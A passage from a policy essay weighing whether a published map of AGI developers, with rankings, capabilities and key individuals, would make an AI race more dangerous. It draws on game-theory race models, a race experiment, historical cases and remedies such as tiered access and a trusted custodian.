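Armstrong and colleagues compared this with two cases in which the teams know less. In the first, each team knows only its own capability, and in the second, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The second case is plausible because a company may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AGI is to build. The table applies their formulas to four examples.

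| Teams | *μ* | *e* | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In this model, the teams are always safest when they know nothing, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less to gain from cutting corners. Knowing everyone's capability is usually worst when skill matters a lot. But when skill matters little and enmity is below its maximum, as in the second row, the teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

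The difference comes from who takes the risks. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, so a team that cuts corners wins only when all the teams are weak. If they know every team's capability, the winner cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. With a high *μ*, a close runner-up is much more likely than all the teams being weak.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, as the last two rows show, and also when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, unless the risk stays at zero. They lower the risk only when *μ* is high and each team knows just its own capability. The risk falls in that case because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

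Each team in this model makes one choice and can't negotiate, inspect the others or respond to cheating. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. Leaving this effect out of the model is a serious limitation for a planner, whose reason for publishing a map is to help rivals agree.

### Races in which the leader can lose

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two rival states, a higher score improves a state's odds of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10 and over 99 per cent when it is 50. As decisiveness rises without limit, the leader's safety approaches the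 earlier result, Δ/*e*.

States that learn how capable their rivals are may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, which has high enmity, public information was riskier than private information (each state knowing just its own capability) only when decisiveness was above about 6. Knowing nothing was still at least as safe as having private information.

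The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the calming effect that public information might have. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public figures might have prevented some of that build-up. Sputnik shows the opposite effect. Its launch in October 1957 publicly demonstrated a small Soviet lead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases show how the model could apply, but they are too few and too different to test it.

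Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in early research and more decisive near the end. If they are right, publishing a ranking of AGI developers was probably fairly safe in 2017 and is becoming more dangerous, especially because the leading American developers are only months apart.

A wide gap isn't always reassuring either. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising related work by Stafford and colleagues, report that a wider gap makes a race more dangerous when enmity is high. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, a moderately hostile state that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

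### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

In two recent models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, rivals respond to each other over time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop advancing a technology. Advancing it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once the danger is high enough, each firm would rather stop if the other did too.

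If both firms can see a stop immediately, neither goes past a certain point. But if the news takes too long to arrive, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues to grow. Both firms may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. When the firms only partly trust each other, faster news can prevent an early stop because each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. An early stop becomes possible again once the news is fast enough.

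In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms that can pause and resume development, and found that restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their progress until they release it. Suppose two firms agree to develop at half speed, and each can hide its progress for four months. A firm that secretly worked at full speed would gain two months of full-speed work before its rival could find out. Shortening the period of secrecy reduces the temptation to break the agreement.

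There is little experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people in a game where a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move advanced them 1.5 steps but added to their risk of a setback. The odds of a player choosing an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after their opponent had made one.

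Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both findings are exploratory, because the data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. The researchers varied only the size of the risk, so the experiment can't show whether players would have been safer if they hadn't seen their opponents' moves.

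These results are easier to reconcile by considering what rivals could do with the information. If no agreement is likely, developers who learn they are nearly level have a reason to hurry. If they have agreed to hold back, the same measurements can show whether anyone is cheating.

### Which fields carry the danger

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, judged each kind of openness separately. Sharing source code and scientific ideas makes developers more equal, so a leader may be unable to pause without losing its lead. In his example, making an AI controllable takes six more months once the rest of the system works, and a developer that spends those months on it could lose to a careless one.

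Bostrom thought openness about safety methods was clearly good, provided it didn't reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, because knowing a rival's goals could reassure developers that they would benefit from its success, giving them less reason to cut corners. He was more doubtful about openness on capabilities, which helps governments and the public prepare but may intensify the race. Bostrom was writing about what developers reveal of their own work, but a mapmaker can draw similar distinctions.

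| Field on the map | What a rival could learn | Suggested access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations and their leaders' official posts | How many rivals there are, but little about who is ahead | Public |
| Stated goals, ownership and safety promises | What each developer claims to want and has promised to do | Public |
| Whether a developer has paused, with dates | Whether others are holding back | Public, as soon as someone has confirmed it |
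| Test scores of released models | Who seems to be ahead, though rivals can test these models themselves | Public |
| Abilities of unreleased models; exact computing power | How close the race really is | Evaluators and, under an agreement, its members |
| Participation thresholds and lowest acceptable terms | How hard to bargain | The planner or a custodian |
| Friendships, private opinions and home addresses | Whom to pressure or threaten | Restricted if essential, otherwise left out |

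A list of names can still affect a race by revealing how many competitors there are. In the version of the race model where no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, where *e* is enmity. With *μ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams would each choose complete safety (1), but five would each choose 0.4. But most frontier developers already know about one another, so this matters mainly when a map reveals a competitor that the others had missed.

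An accurate ranking can do much more harm. Suppose two teams with enmity of 0.5 both believe the leader is ahead by 0.4, so the leader chooses safety of 0.8. If a new map shows the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. The map could equally show a lead of 0.5, which would make the race completely safe, but the mapmaker can't know which lead it will show before collecting the data.

Facts can also become more sensitive when combined. American secrecy rules let officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals something that the separate facts don't.

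### Threats, spies and lobbyists

A map that names individuals can expose them to harassment or worse. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat to its offices. Some people signed the employees' letter anonymously, and a map that inferred their views from friendships or past jobs could undo their anonymity.

Working on a technology can become dangerous when states see it as a threat, as happened in Iran's nuclear programme. In 2007 the UN Security Council put Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a public sanctions list that briefly described each man's work. A bomb injured Abbasi-Davani in 2010, and gunfire killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020. Their attackers probably didn't find them through the list, since intelligence agencies have their own sources. But the case is a good reason not to describe a researcher as someone whose loss would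 cripple a project, and a map of "key individuals" comes close to doing that.

Privacy law may limit the map too. The EU's data protection law can cover personal information that is already public, and it gives extra protection to information about political opinions. It allows some exemptions for research and journalism, but a mapmaker would need legal advice on whether one applies before recording which officials privately favour a pause.

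Spies could use a map to find people with access to valuable secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. A spy trying to recruit a similar engineer would want to know who works on which system, who has money troubles and who has fallen out with an employer. Planners rarely need these details and can leave them out of the map.

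Lobbyists would be more interested in undecided officials and the people those officials trust. However, large companies can pay for their own maps, so keeping a planner's map secret may mainly disadvantage campaigners and small countries. That is a good argument for publishing who holds formal authority over a decision, but a much weaker one for publishing guesses about how to influence those people.

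### Statements made to score well

If a map scores developers on safety, they have a reason to improve their scores in the easiest way they can. A company could publish a vague policy to fill an empty field, or promise to pause under conditions it expects never to arise.

A developer could also exaggerate its abilities. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) notes that firms may disclose progress to signal strength or to drive risk-averse competitors out of a race. If the competitors stay in, exaggeration can make the race more dangerous, as Soviet exaggeration about missiles did. A publisher should therefore label a developer's claims about itself as unverified until someone independent has checked them.

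The mapmaker may also come under pressure to alter the map. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports used to rank countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2021 an investigation by WilmerHale found that staff, under pressure from the Bank's leaders, had changed China's data for the 2018 edition, raising the country from 85th to 78th. The Bank stopped publishing the ranking. If regulators or investors came to rely on a ranking of AI developers, its publisher could expect similar pressure, particularly if the developers helped fund it.

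### Ways to limit the harm

| Remedy | What it protects | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public roles only | Private lives and friendships | Hides informal influence |
| Aggregated figures | Each developer's exact position | Easy to work backward from when there are few developers |
| Tiered access | Sensitive fields that some readers need | Leaks, and disputes over who gets in |
| Trusted custodian | Bargaining limits and unreleased capabilities | Every party has to trust the same body |
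| Right of correction | People and companies that a map misdescribes | Companies may use it to press for flattering entries |

The simplest remedy is to list only public roles. The map could show that a company's head of safety advises on releases, and include the person's name only if the company publishes it. This would leave out many ties that a planner needs to find brokers, so the planner would have to keep a fuller private version.

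Combining figures to hide individual ones works poorly for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Suppose a map gives the combined computing power of three developers as 100 units, and one of them has published its own figure of 45. A second developer with 35 units can work out that the third has 20. American competition authorities once had a rule of thumb for hospitals and other health-care providers that shared prices or wages through a third party. The data had to be more than three months old and come from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any figure. The authorities withdrew that guidance in 2023, but a mapmaker could still use it to test whether figures are safely combined. A total for the three leading AI developers would fail because it covers fewer than five.

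With tiered access, anyone could read the basic map, vetted researchers and government institutes could see more, and only the parties to an agreement could see the data used to check compliance. Each new reader of the restricted data adds to the risk of a leak. If each one independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 per cent with ten readers and 39 per cent with 50. The publisher also has to explain who qualifies for access. If only developers and governments can see the evidence, the people affected by AGI can't judge whether either is telling the truth.

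A custodian would hold the sensitive data and publish only conclusions. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something like this when it inspects nuclear sites, keeping much of what countries tell it confidential but publishing its conclusions about whether their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. A custodian for AI could likewise confirm that no developer had exceeded an agreed limit on training, without revealing how close each had come.

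The custodian would still have to be careful about what its silence implied. If it announced only good news, for example by telling a leader when its lead was long enough to allow complete safety, developers would soon realise that no announcement meant a close race. They would then respond as if they had read the ranking. Answering a fixed set of questions on fixed dates would reveal less.

A right of correction takes little effort and works with all the other remedies. The publisher could send each organisation or named person their entry two weeks before publication and ask for evidence of any mistake. Correcting mistakes is already a legal duty in some cases, since EU law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. The publisher should keep the final decision on disputed judgements and log the changes that companies request, so that readers can see which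 companies are trying to improve their entries.

A mapmaker who is unsure whether to publish a field, such as a ranking, should restrict access to it at first. They can make it public later, but can't undo the disclosure once rivals have read it.
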